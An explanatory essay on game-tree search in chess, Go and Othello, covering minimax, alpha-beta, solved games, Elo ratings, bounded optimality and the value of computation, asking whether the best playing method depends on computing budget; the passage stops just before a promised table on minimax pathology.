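# Does the best way to play chess and Go depend on how much computing power is available?

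## What would a perfect player compute, and why can it not be done?

Chess and Go are two-player games with no luck and no hidden information. A computer with unlimited time and memory could play either game perfectly by following every possible continuation to its end and working backwards from the results. No real computer can do this. The programs that now beat every human player look ahead a limited distance, give most moves little or no attention, and estimate which side is better placed in the positions where they stop. Programmers have changed these methods several times since 1950, while computers have become many millions of times faster. The best way to choose a move may therefore depend on the *budget*, the amount of computation a program can use to choose it.

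### The game tree and minimax

A *game tree* starts from any position and branches to each position that one legal move can produce, then branches again from each of those, until every line ends in a finished game. Each position in the tree is a *node*, the nodes at the tips are *leaves*, and one move by one player is a *ply*. Chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, so a game of forty moves has eighty plies.

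A player who could see the whole tree would still need a rule for choosing a move. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, Black has three replies to each, and the game then ends with a score. White wants a high score and Black wants a low one.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What Black will allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 7 | 1 |

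Black chooses the reply, so White should compare the worst outcomes of the three moves and choose move A, whose worst outcome, 3, is the highest. Move B has a 9 under it, the largest number, but Black will choose the 2 instead. The rule, called *minimax*, is to take the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's, carrying the values back to the root.

The same step works at any depth. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it as a single recursion. If the game is over at position p, its value V(p) is the final result. Otherwise, V(p) is the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m, where p·m is the position after m. The minus sign is there because each value is from the viewpoint of the player to move, and one player's gain is the other's loss. *Perfect play* means always choosing a move that preserves this value.

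### Alpha-beta

Minimax as just described examines all nine leaves of the small tree, but six are enough to reach the same answer. After working through move A, White is sure of 3. Under move B, the first reply gives 2, so B cannot be worth more than 2 whatever the other replies lead to, and the search can skip the 9 and the 4. Under move C, the first reply gives 6, which does not rule C out, but the second gives 1, which does, so the search can skip the third.

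This method is called *alpha-beta* search, after its two bounds. Alpha is the score that the player to move can already count on, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already limit that player. The search skips only positions that cannot affect the value at the root. In a passage reproduced by the Chessprogramming wiki, Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program, credited the name to John McCarthy and insisted that alpha-beta is not a heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that might fail.

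How much it skips depends on the order of the moves. If the 1 under move C had come first, the search would have needed five leaves instead of six. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the procedure in 1975. For a tree with b moves at every node and a depth of d plies, alpha-beta with ideal ordering examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. In the small tree b is 3 and d is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

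The formula counts the leaves needed for two proofs. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, a search must examine one good move at each of White's turns but every reply at each of Black's, so the tree branches only at every other ply. Proving that White can get no more requires the same search with the colours exchanged. The two proofs share one leaf, so the formula subtracts 1. Together they require about twice the square root of the b^d leaves in the full tree, which lets ideal alpha-beta search almost twice as deep as plain minimax with the same effort. In the wiki's example, with 40 moves in each position and a depth of 8, plain minimax examines 6,553,600,000,000 leaves and ideal alpha-beta examines 5,119,999.

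Ideal ordering would require knowing the best moves beforehand, so programs guess the order, usually from a shallower search of the same position. According to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the guesses are good enough that programs can often come close to the ideal order. Cutoffs alone reduce the 30 to 40 legal moves in a typical chess position to an effective choice of about six per ply, so the number of positions to search grows more slowly with depth, but still exponentially.

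### Poe's objection and Shannon's answer

The idea of a game tree was not obvious in the nineteenth century, though it looks obvious once stated. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay arguing, correctly, that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, concealed a human player. He also argued that no machine could play chess at all, in a passage quoted by Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an entry in an online reference work. Poe wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the data, but that "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's will interrupts whatever the machine had determined. He thought this conclusion could be proved mathematically.

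Poe is right that a position does not determine the opponent's reply, but his conclusion does not follow, because a machine does not need to predict the reply. It can examine every possible reply and use minimax to reduce them to a single number.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set this out in a paper that founded the field, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He disputed a different step in Poe's reasoning. Poe had argued that the Turk's occasional losses pointed to a man inside, because a true machine would always win. Shannon called this a plain non sequitur, because a machine that sometimes wins may be far easier to build than one that always does. He also knew that Torres y Quevedo had built a device in 1914 that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate against any defence.

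Shannon's perfect player considers every move in the current position, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game in each variation. This tree of variations is finite because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The player works backwards from the ends to determine which of three kinds of position it faces: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon took from von Neumann and Morgenstern the game theory theorem that every position belongs to one of these three kinds. He also imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellect. They would draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

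Arbital calls such a procedure an *unbounded solution*, meaning that it is fully specified and would work with unlimited computing power. The entry argues that unbounded solutions are valuable because a person who cannot state one does not yet understand what work the problem requires. Unlike Poe, Shannon could state one for chess. The entry also acknowledges that such a solution may be of little practical use. Shannon's paper came 47 years before the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

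Shannon estimated how much computation perfect chess would take. With about 30 legal moves in a position, a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, so a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine calculating one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. That is true but a large understatement, since his figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

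Even with faster machines and alpha-beta pruning, searching chess to the end would take far too long. In the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) estimates that present hardware, with up to 100,000 processor cores, is about 10⁸ times as fast as Shannon assumed. Ideal alpha-beta would cut the 10¹²⁰ lines to about 10⁶⁰. With both, the search would still take more than 10³⁸ years, and the universe is only a little over 10¹⁰ years old. Shannon did not have alpha-beta. McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* page, later remarked that human players prune this way all the time, but that the early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, had not noticed it.

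Shannon therefore turned to a player that is good but not perfect. Instead of the game's final result, it uses an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates the value of a position without searching further. The example in his paper gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook against Black's bishop and pawn, one isolated pawn where Black has none, and four more legal moves than Black, the estimate is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9 of a pawn in White's favour.

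The machine then searches a few plies, applies the formula where it stops, and carries the scores back by minimax as if they were final results of the game. Shannon described the coefficients as rough guesses and warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. In the middle of a queen exchange, for example, one side is a queen ahead for a single ply, so the score is meaningless. He also distinguished searching every move to a fixed depth from searching a selected few more deeply, a choice that divided chess programmers for decades.

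### How many positions are there?

Counting lines of play exaggerates the task, because many lines lead to the same position. A two-by-two Go board has only 57 legal positions, yet *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports 386,356,909,593 possible games on it. A machine with enough memory could work out each position once and look it up afterwards. Shannon also considered this approach, as a "dictionary" with the correct move for every possible position.

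For chess, Shannon estimated the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³, using a simple formula for placing all 32 pieces. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, by John Tromp, gives a much better estimate. Tromp drew two million random arrangements and, with helpers, determined whether each was legal by constructing a game that leads to it or proving that no game can. In the discussion thread *On the number of chess positions*, he gives the combined estimate as 4.822 × 10⁴⁴, with an error of about half a per cent. Nearly all of these positions contain pieces promoted from pawns. Daniel Gourion has proved that without promotion there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal diagrams.

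Go has a larger board, 19 lines by 19, and each of its 361 points is empty, black or white. A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches an empty point, and about 1.2 per cent of the 3³⁶¹ possible arrangements are legal. The exact count has 171 digits and begins 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰; the Chessprogramming wiki dates it to 20 January 2016. Tromp and Farnebäck found it by sweeping across the board point by point, keeping only the information along the moving edge that affects what may legally follow. Listing the positions one by one becomes hopeless even on a six-by-six board. They counted the positions without working out who wins from any of them.

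### What complexity theory does and does not imply

These numbers rule out going through every position, but they don't show that perfect play is difficult, because a game with a huge tree can still have a simple rule for perfect play. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. However large the piles are, a player can tell who should win without any search by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11 in binary) have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

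Complexity theory partly answers whether chess or Go has such a short cut. It studies how work grows with the size of a problem, so it needs boards of every size, N squares by N, with correspondingly more pieces. Regan explains that for any computer program that runs within n units of memory, one can set up a chess position, on a board moderately larger than n, that is winning exactly when the program ends with a given answer. A fast general method for large-board chess would therefore be a fast method for everything that such programs can compute.

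N×N chess is complete for polynomial space if a suitably extended fifty-move rule applies, and complete for exponential time if no such rule does. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Tromp and Farnebäck recount that Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that Go is at least as hard as everything in polynomial space. In 1983 Robson showed that Go is complete for exponential time under the basic ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately retaking a single stone if that would restore the previous position. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve all positions of the versions complete for exponential time in a time that grows only as a power of N. Nearly all specialists believe the same is true of the polynomial-space versions, but no one has proved it.

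These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, but ordinary chess is always played on 64 squares. It has a finite number of positions, so in theory a large enough table could solve it. Regan therefore writes that the results "do not dictate high complexity" at N = 8, though he thinks they strongly hint at it. His caution is justified, because generalised checkers is hard in the same sense and people have still solved checkers on the ordinary board. A compact exact rule for ordinary chess remains logically possible, though Shannon doubted that anyone would find one because the rules of the game are so arbitrary and complicated.

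### Solved games

"Solved" has several meanings. A game is *ultra-weakly* solved when somebody has proved who wins from the starting position, even if the proof gives no usable strategy. Shannon's paper contains a similar argument about a version of chess that lets players pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position that has no winning move. White can therefore at least draw, though the proof does not identify a good move. A *weak* solution also gives a strategy that secures the result from the starting position with reasonable resources. A *strong* solution covers every position that legal play can reach.

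Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a weak solution to checkers in 2007. They combined a search forward from the starting position with stored tables of endings, and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

More recently, Takizawa (2023) claimed in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play in Othello on the normal 8×8 board ends in a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, and his computation searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. He began with the 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares and used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. From these he picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove the draw. To check the predictions, he searched ahead to positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax can solve exactly. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, he corrected the estimate and added the positions that the proof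 now required, repeating this until none were left. He solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares this way, and all 2,587 predictions held.

Much of the work went into positions where one side was obviously far ahead. A strong player would dismiss them at a glance, but a proof has to cover them because an estimate of who is winning can be wrong.

The Othello claim has had some scrutiny. In a forum thread opened by ernest (2023), *Othello is solved (weakly)*, John Kominek asked whether Takizawa's changes to Edax had removed every unsound shortcut. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the altered code and approved it, explaining that the program already switches off its risky pruning when it solves a position exactly. He checked the code and a small test of 37 positions, but not the computation itself. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article for the Information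 Processing Society of Japan, cautioned that the paper had been neither peer reviewed nor replicated when he wrote in late 2023. Takizawa has published his programs and raw results so that others can repeat the work, but until a repetition is reported, the solution remains a credible claim, less firmly established than the solution of checkers.

Takizawa says the result only just qualifies as a weak solution. His player never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. His later paper proposes an intermediate standard, *semi-strong* solving, which covers every position that can arise while at least one side plays perfectly. He solved Othello on a 6×6 board to this standard. An attempt to list all the reachable positions on that board ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

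Chess has strong solutions only for endings with few pieces. A *tablebase* stores the exact result of each such position, and its makers build it backwards, by retrograde analysis:

1. List every arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each side to move, and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark as won every position from which some move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent.
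3. Mark as lost every position from which all moves lead to positions already marked as won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Whatever has no mark is a draw.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, and a promotion leads to one with different pieces, so the tables for those endings must be built first. The number of rounds it takes to mark a position gives its distance to checkmate. The table contains no estimates, so it needs no evaluation function.

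The results surprised experts from the beginning. Players had believed that a rook defending against a queen must stay close to its king. Regan recounts that Ken Thompson's table showed the rook can often move away from the king and hold out for as many as 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against Thompson's program, Belle. Browne failed, studied the ending at length, and on his second try captured the rook on move 50, the last move the rules allowed.

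A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and the Lomonosov tables, computed in Moscow, cover all positions with up to seven. They include a win that takes 545 moves. The tables occupy 140 terabytes, compared with 7.1 gigabytes for a widely used five-piece set. The formats are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that each added piece makes the tables more than a hundred times larger. Work on eight-piece tables was under way when Regan wrote, and he thought it impossible to estimate when it might finish.

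### The Elo scale

With no exact values for most positions, the usual way to rank programs is by their results against one another. The standard scale is the *Elo rating*, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1971. It rests on one assumption: the difference x between two players' ratings determines the share of the points that the stronger player should expect, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. In the form that Regan gives, the expected share is

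p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

If one player is rated 2800 and another 2600, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 points per game. Over a hundred games, that is about 76 points, for example from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. With a 400-point difference, the stronger player should score about 91 per cent. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less.

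Chess players with a rating of about 2200 or more are called masters, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, and programs have since gone far beyond 3000. But only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result, so a rating alone does not measure how far a player is from perfect play.

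## In what sense can the best method depend on the computing budget?

An Elo rating applies to a program running on particular hardware under a particular time limit. Most programs play better with more time, but some gain more from it than others. Strength therefore depends on both the method m and the computing budget per move C, and can be written as S(m, C), the rating that m achieves against a fixed set of opponents when it can use C on each move. The best method at budget C is the one with the highest S(m, C). It depends on the budget if different methods are best at different values of C.

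With unlimited computation, all correct methods would have almost the same rating. Plain minimax, alpha-beta and a complete tablebase would all choose moves that preserve the value of the position, so every game between two of them would end in the result of perfect play. With a finite budget, they perform very differently, because no machine could store a complete tablebase for chess, and alpha-beta searches much deeper than plain minimax.

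Such differences alone do not make the best method depend on the budget. Alpha-beta is at least as good as plain minimax on both slow and fast machines, so a programmer choosing between them does not need to know the machine's speed. The speed matters only if there is a *crossover*, a budget at which one method overtakes another.

### Two methods that cross

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the budget C is the number of nodes that a program can examine for each move, and two methods have these ratings:

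- Method A: 1000 + 200·log₁₀(C)
- Method B: 400 + 300·log₁₀(C)

Method A is rated 600 points higher than method B at a budget of one node, but each tenfold increase in the budget adds 200 points to A's rating and 300 to B's. The ratings are equal when 100·log₁₀(C) = 600, where C is the budget in nodes. This gives a budget of 10⁶ nodes, at which both methods are rated 2200.

| Nodes per move | Method A | Method B | Best available |
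|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1800 | 1600 | 1800 |
| 10⁶ | 2200 | 2200 | 2200 |
| 10⁸ | 2600 | 2800 | 2800 |

A should score about 76 per cent against B at 10⁴ nodes, but only about 24 per cent at 10⁸ nodes. A tournament at either budget would have a clear winner, but that winner would be the weaker method at the other budget.

A programmer who always uses the better method gets the higher of the two ratings at each budget. This rating doesn't jump at the crossover, because both methods are rated 2200 there, but it begins to rise by 300 points for each tenfold increase in budget instead of 200. It could still jump if somebody discovered B only after budgets had passed 10⁶.

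The same formulas show how much extra hardware would make up for using the worse method. To match B's rating at budget C, A needs k times that budget, where log₁₀(k) = ½·log₁₀(C) − 3. At 10⁸ nodes, k is 10, and at 10¹⁰ nodes it is 100. If both methods gained 200 points for each tenfold increase in budget, k would be the same at every budget, and a machine faster by a fixed factor would always close the gap.

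The answer also depends on what counts as a method. A programmer could put A and B into a single program that checks its budget and runs whichever is better. That program would be the best at every budget, so there would be no crossover, but the way it chooses moves would still depend on the budget, switching between A and B at 10⁶ nodes.

### Bounded optimality

The standard theory of such choices compares whole programs. Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI research had aimed at the wrong ideal. A *perfectly rational* player always makes the choice with the highest expected value at the moment it has to choose. No real machine can do this in a game like chess, because working out the choice takes time. Researchers had therefore settled for *calculative rationality*, which requires only that a program eventually find the right choice. Hüllermeier,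 Mohr and colleagues, in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), describe this as a requirement "for computability but not for complexity". Exhaustive search meets the requirement, but Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program using it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose the right move.

Their alternative is *bounded optimality*, which means being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. In their notation, the bounded-optimal program is

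l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l in L_M.

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average result program l achieves when run on M in those environments, and argmax selects the program with the highest average. This average reflects what a program does in the time available, including any losses on the clock.

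In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the environment is tournament games against some population of human grandmasters, and the machine is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one of those that do must have the best expected score. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, even though no machine can run a perfectly rational one. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the bounded-optimal program for their example.

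Because M appears in the formula, a different machine may have a different best program. The definition alone doesn't show whether this happens in any particular game, but Russell and Subramanian prove that it happens in a much simpler kind of problem. A machine has a list of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and a fixed expected reward, and it must act by a known deadline. The bounded-optimal program is the procedure with the highest reward among those that finish in time. Their example has three procedures, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The first is the best choice for a deadline of 4 seconds, the second for 6 seconds and the third for 8 seconds. The best reward rises in steps, unlike the smooth curves in the invented example, because an unfinished procedure contributes nothing.

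Demanding the very best program is often too strict to allow general theorems, so they also define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets the worst-case form of this standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**).

V* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. A program may fall short of the best, as long as it would catch up in all sufficiently complex environments on a machine faster by a constant factor. Computer scientists compare sorting methods in the same way, ignoring constant factors in their running time.

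Ordinary chess has only one board size, so the average-case form of the definition fits it better. That form drops n and compares average results. The size of k is crucial here. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met either standard "unless k were enormous", and exhaustive search would need an enormous k to meet the standard in chess. In the two-curve example, method A needs a larger k at each larger budget, so no single k works for every budget.

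They also show that a machine faster by a constant factor is enough to handle a deadline that is not known beforehand. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two units, four units, eight units and so on, and keeps the best answer it has found. If the deadline arrives at time T, one run in the series was designed for a deadline of at least T but less than 2T. That run and all the earlier ones together take less than 4T, so on a machine four times as fast they finish before time T. Chess programs do something similar when they search to depth one, then two, then three, until time runs out. The best method still depends on the budget, because the series contains a separate best procedure for each deadline.

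Russell and Subramanian speculated that designs which meet the asymptotic standard would be stable over "reasonably wide variations in machine speed and size", as long as the machine was neither too small nor powerful enough to compute the ideal decision outright. They had no proof of this for any game. Their theorems are about choosing among procedures that have already been supplied, and their worked application is a simulated mail sorter, in which a bounded-optimal sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. Experiments are needed to determine whether chess and Go methods are stable in this sense.

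### The value of a computation

Bounded optimality sets a standard for complete programs but doesn't specify what a program should do next in the middle of a search. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already approached that problem by treating each step of a search as a decision with a cost and a benefit. Looking at a node doesn't change the board, so it is useful only if it may lead the program to choose a better move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* in general form as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop searching and move.

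The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let α be the estimated value of the move that currently looks best, and let p(x) be the probability density of the value x that some other move may have after further search. The program will switch to the other move only if x turns out to be greater than α, so the expected benefit is

∫ p(x)·(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

Suppose the best move so far is worth 0.5 of a pawn and another move is worth 0.3. A deeper search of the second move has a 20 per cent chance of raising its value to 0.9 and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.15. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.08 of a pawn. If the time needed is worth 0.05 of a pawn, the program should search deeper. If the program is short of time and the same amount of time is worth 0.1, it should not, even though the position and the estimates are the same.

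Alpha-beta is the special case of this scheme in which a program skips a node only when examining it would have exactly zero benefit. A program guided by the value of computation also skips nodes that could change its choice of move but probably will not, or that would probably improve it only slightly. This saves more computation, but the program is no longer guaranteed to find the same move as full minimax.

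Russell and Wefald tried this in Othello with a program called MGSS*. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, and it examined significantly fewer nodes. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, an early follow-up whose online copy carries a much later date, improved the method by letting the program decide about each successor of a node separately. He adjusted the cost of time until the new version played at least as well as alpha-beta, and then counted nodes:

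| Opponent | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Nodes, Russell's program | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The saving was about fivefold against the shallow search and sixtyfold against the deeper one. This is consistent with careful node selection becoming more valuable as the budget grows, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two depths and 24 games. An equally strong player would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. Node counts also leave out the extra work the program must do to estimate the value of each node before examining it.

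Both Othello programs used a *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last before the move. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption is "untenable in general". Suppose that a promising move has two replies that both appear to refute it. The move's minimax value is the lower of the two results, so finding a flaw in only one refutation doesn't change it. Neither computation has any value alone, although the two together might show that the move is the best one.

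A program also needs to take later computation into account when it values its moves. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. Every box holds an unknown amount of money drawn from the same distribution, and a player must choose a room and then keep the contents of one box. The rooms are equally good if the player has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the player can look inside the boxes after entering. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100, for example, the best of two boxes averages about 67 and the best of five about 83. The best first step therefore depends on how much the player can learn before choosing a box.

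Calculating the full value of a computation, including the later computations it may lead to, is generally intractable and can be as hard as the original search. A program that tried to do this exactly would use up its whole budget choosing which computations to run. The value of computation is therefore an ideal for comparing practical rules.

### One problem with three objectives

In July 2026 Alexander Tuisov, in *Search as Computation Allocation*, brought several kinds of search into one mathematical model. A program performs computations, each with a cost, and updates its beliefs about the problem. It then stops and returns an answer, and nobody cares how it got there except for the cost. The model has three versions, which differ in what the program must achieve:

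- With a fixed budget, it minimises the expected loss from its final answer without spending more than B.
- With a price on computation, it minimises the expected loss plus λ times the total cost, where λ is the price per unit.
- With a demand for proof, it minimises the expected cost of reaching an answer that is certain to have zero loss.

In each version, the best attainable loss with budget b remaining is the smaller of the loss from stopping now and the lowest expected loss from doing one more computation that fits within b and then continuing in the best possible way. The same rule gives the loss after that computation, with a smaller remaining budget, so it defines the ideal search one step at a time, much as minimax defines perfect play.

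Tuisov's distinction between playing well and proving something helps explain why Takizawa's Othello proof had to cover hopelessly one-sided positions. A program trying to play well on a fixed computing budget would do better to ignore most of them. The two tasks differ in their objectives as well as in the amount of computation.

Tuisov works out a similar contrast for route finding. The A* method extends the partial route with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h is never too high, the final route is provably the cheapest. Weighted A* uses g + w·h instead, with w greater than 1, to rely more on the estimate. Under some simplifying assumptions, Tuisov shows that the weighted order has the highest single-step value when the aim is to improve on a known route within a limited budget. However, weighted A* generally cannot prove that its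 route is the cheapest, because its score may exceed the true cost.

He also shows why a program should not simply search where it is most uncertain. His example has two unknown facts. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the first is a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess loses only 0.01. The second has a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the program expects, and a wrong guess loses 1. Finding out the first fact resolves more uncertainty, 1 bit against about 0.47, but it reduces the expected loss by only 0.005, while finding out the second reduces it by 0.1. A program that seeks information for its own sake would choose the first fact, even though the second is worth twenty times as much, and with other numbers the ratio could be arbitrarily large.

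The paper contains no experiments, and Tuisov does not claim that any one rule for choosing computations is best everywhere. He treats the familiar rules as different approximations to the same ideal. His theory leaves open which approximation works best at a given budget, as Russell and Subramanian's did.

### What an unbounded solution teaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses Shannon's exhaustive search to argue that a solution for unlimited computation shows what work a real program has to do. Chess provides good evidence for part of this claim. Minimax defines exactly how the value of a move depends on the replies to it, so a programmer can turn it into code, unlike a vague instruction to evaluate the "ideal goodness" of each move. Shannon's practical program and alpha-beta both kept the minimax rule.

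The claim is weaker for the rest of the work. Exhaustive search examines everything, so it doesn't help decide which positions to examine first or when to stop, which are the main decisions at a finite budget. Russell and Subramanian went further and wrote that simple designs that are correct in principle may be poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones, though they described this as a belief and acknowledged that they had not proved it.

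Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has raised the more specific objection that minimax leaves out what a player of limited ability can learn from an opponent's moves. If a strong opponent makes a move that looks terrible, the opponent has probably seen something the player missed. In another invented example, a program rates a queen sacrifice as a blunder but allows a 5 per cent chance that it has missed a winning follow-up. A strong opponent would always play the sacrifice if it worked, and would play it by mistake 2 per cent of the time if it did not. Once the opponent plays it, the chance that it works rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72 per cent. The program should then use much more of its computing budget to look for the follow-up.

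The size of this correction depends on the opponent's alternatives. If the opponent was losing anyway and would try an unsound sacrifice half the time, the same calculation gives less than 10 per cent. Ordinary minimax doesn't take either number into account, because it gives the position after the sacrifice the same value however the players reached it.

The objection disappears with unlimited computation. A complete search would already include any follow-up, so the opponent's decision to play the sacrifice would add no information. Ngo accepts this, but argues that a kind of reasoning that is useless to a perfect player can be important to a limited one, so a programmer who only tries to approximate the perfect player may never think of including it.

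Even with unlimited computation, minimax treats all moves that lead to a draw with perfect play as equal, although some are much harder for a fallible opponent to answer. Suppose that after one move all thirty of the opponent's replies hold the draw, and that after another only one reply does. Both moves have the same minimax value, so the minimax rule does not favour either. If the opponent finds the only good reply 60 per cent of the time and loses otherwise, the second move has an expected score of 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7 points. The first move gives 0.5 if the game then continues to a draw. A perfect player takes no risk by choosing the second move, since the worst result is still a draw.

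The same is true of lost positions, where every move loses against perfect play. Ngo gives the example of LeelaPieceOdds, a chess program designed to beat humans after starting with one or more pieces missing. If enough material is missing, the starting position is presumably lost, and minimax would rate every move the same. To win, the program needs to find moves that people answer badly.

This gap concerns the goal of Shannon's procedure, and a different unbounded solution could fill it. Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational chess player maximises its expected points against a stated population of opponents, so it would choose the harder problem in the example above. A complete specification of that player must include who the opponents are and how they make mistakes, whereas minimax needs only the rules of the game. A program with the highest possible score against one population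 might do worse against another, so the best method at a given budget can also depend on the opponents.

Whether a program should play predictably can depend on whether its opponents prepare before the game. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, considers players who have little time during a game but plenty beforehand. In one of his examples, both players use the chess program Stockfish for one second per move, but they can also memorise moves that Stockfish found in an hour. If one player always makes the same move in a given position, the other can prepare a short line of very strong moves, follow it until well ahead, and win from there with ordinary one-second moves. If the first player varies its moves, the number of positions its opponent must memorise grows quickly, but the first player sometimes has to play a move it considers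 second best.

With unlimited computation, a player can use the same minimax move every time, because no opponent can beat it by preparing. In Orton's model of limited players, the best strategies must include randomness. He proves a minimum amount for the case in which the hour-long moves would always beat the strategy, and this minimum rises as memorising positions takes fewer resources. The result applies to opponents who know whom they will face and have time to prepare. Against an opponent who has not prepared for it, a limited program may still do best by always playing the strongest move it can find.

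## What goes wrong when a perfect method is cut short?

Chess programs apply minimax to estimates instead of final results, and the theory of perfect play doesn't guarantee that this will work. Taking the maximum or minimum of several faulty estimates can give a less reliable answer than a single direct estimate.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found simple games in which searching deeper with minimax leads to worse decisions. Researchers call this *minimax pathology*, or lookahead pathology, and a small model can reproduce it.

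In the model, every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The values of the two resulting positions are independent. An evaluation function misjudges 10 per cent of positions, at random.

Let p be the share of positions that are won for the player to move. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, which happens with probability p². The share therefore stays the same from level to level if p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

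A program that evaluates its current position directly is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it instead looks one ply ahead, evaluates the two resulting positions, and calls the current position won if at least one looks lost for the opponent.

| The two resulting positions | How often | True value now | When the program is wrong | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both won for the opponent | p² = 0.382 | Lost | At least one estimate is wrong | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
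| One won, one lost | 2p(1 − p) = 0.472 | Won | Only the estimate of the lost one is wrong | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Both lost for the opponent | (1 − p)² = 0.146 | Won | Both estimates are wrong | 0.1² = 0.01 |

The total error is 0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01 = 0.1165, or about 11.7 per cent. Looking ahead has made the program less accurate. Most of the error comes from lost positions, where wrongly judging just one of the two replies to be winning is enough to mislead the program.

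Repeating the calculation gives the error for deeper searches. The last column shows how often the program finds the winning move when only one of its two moves wins. The program searches the position after each move to the depth shown and guesses when the two positions look equal.

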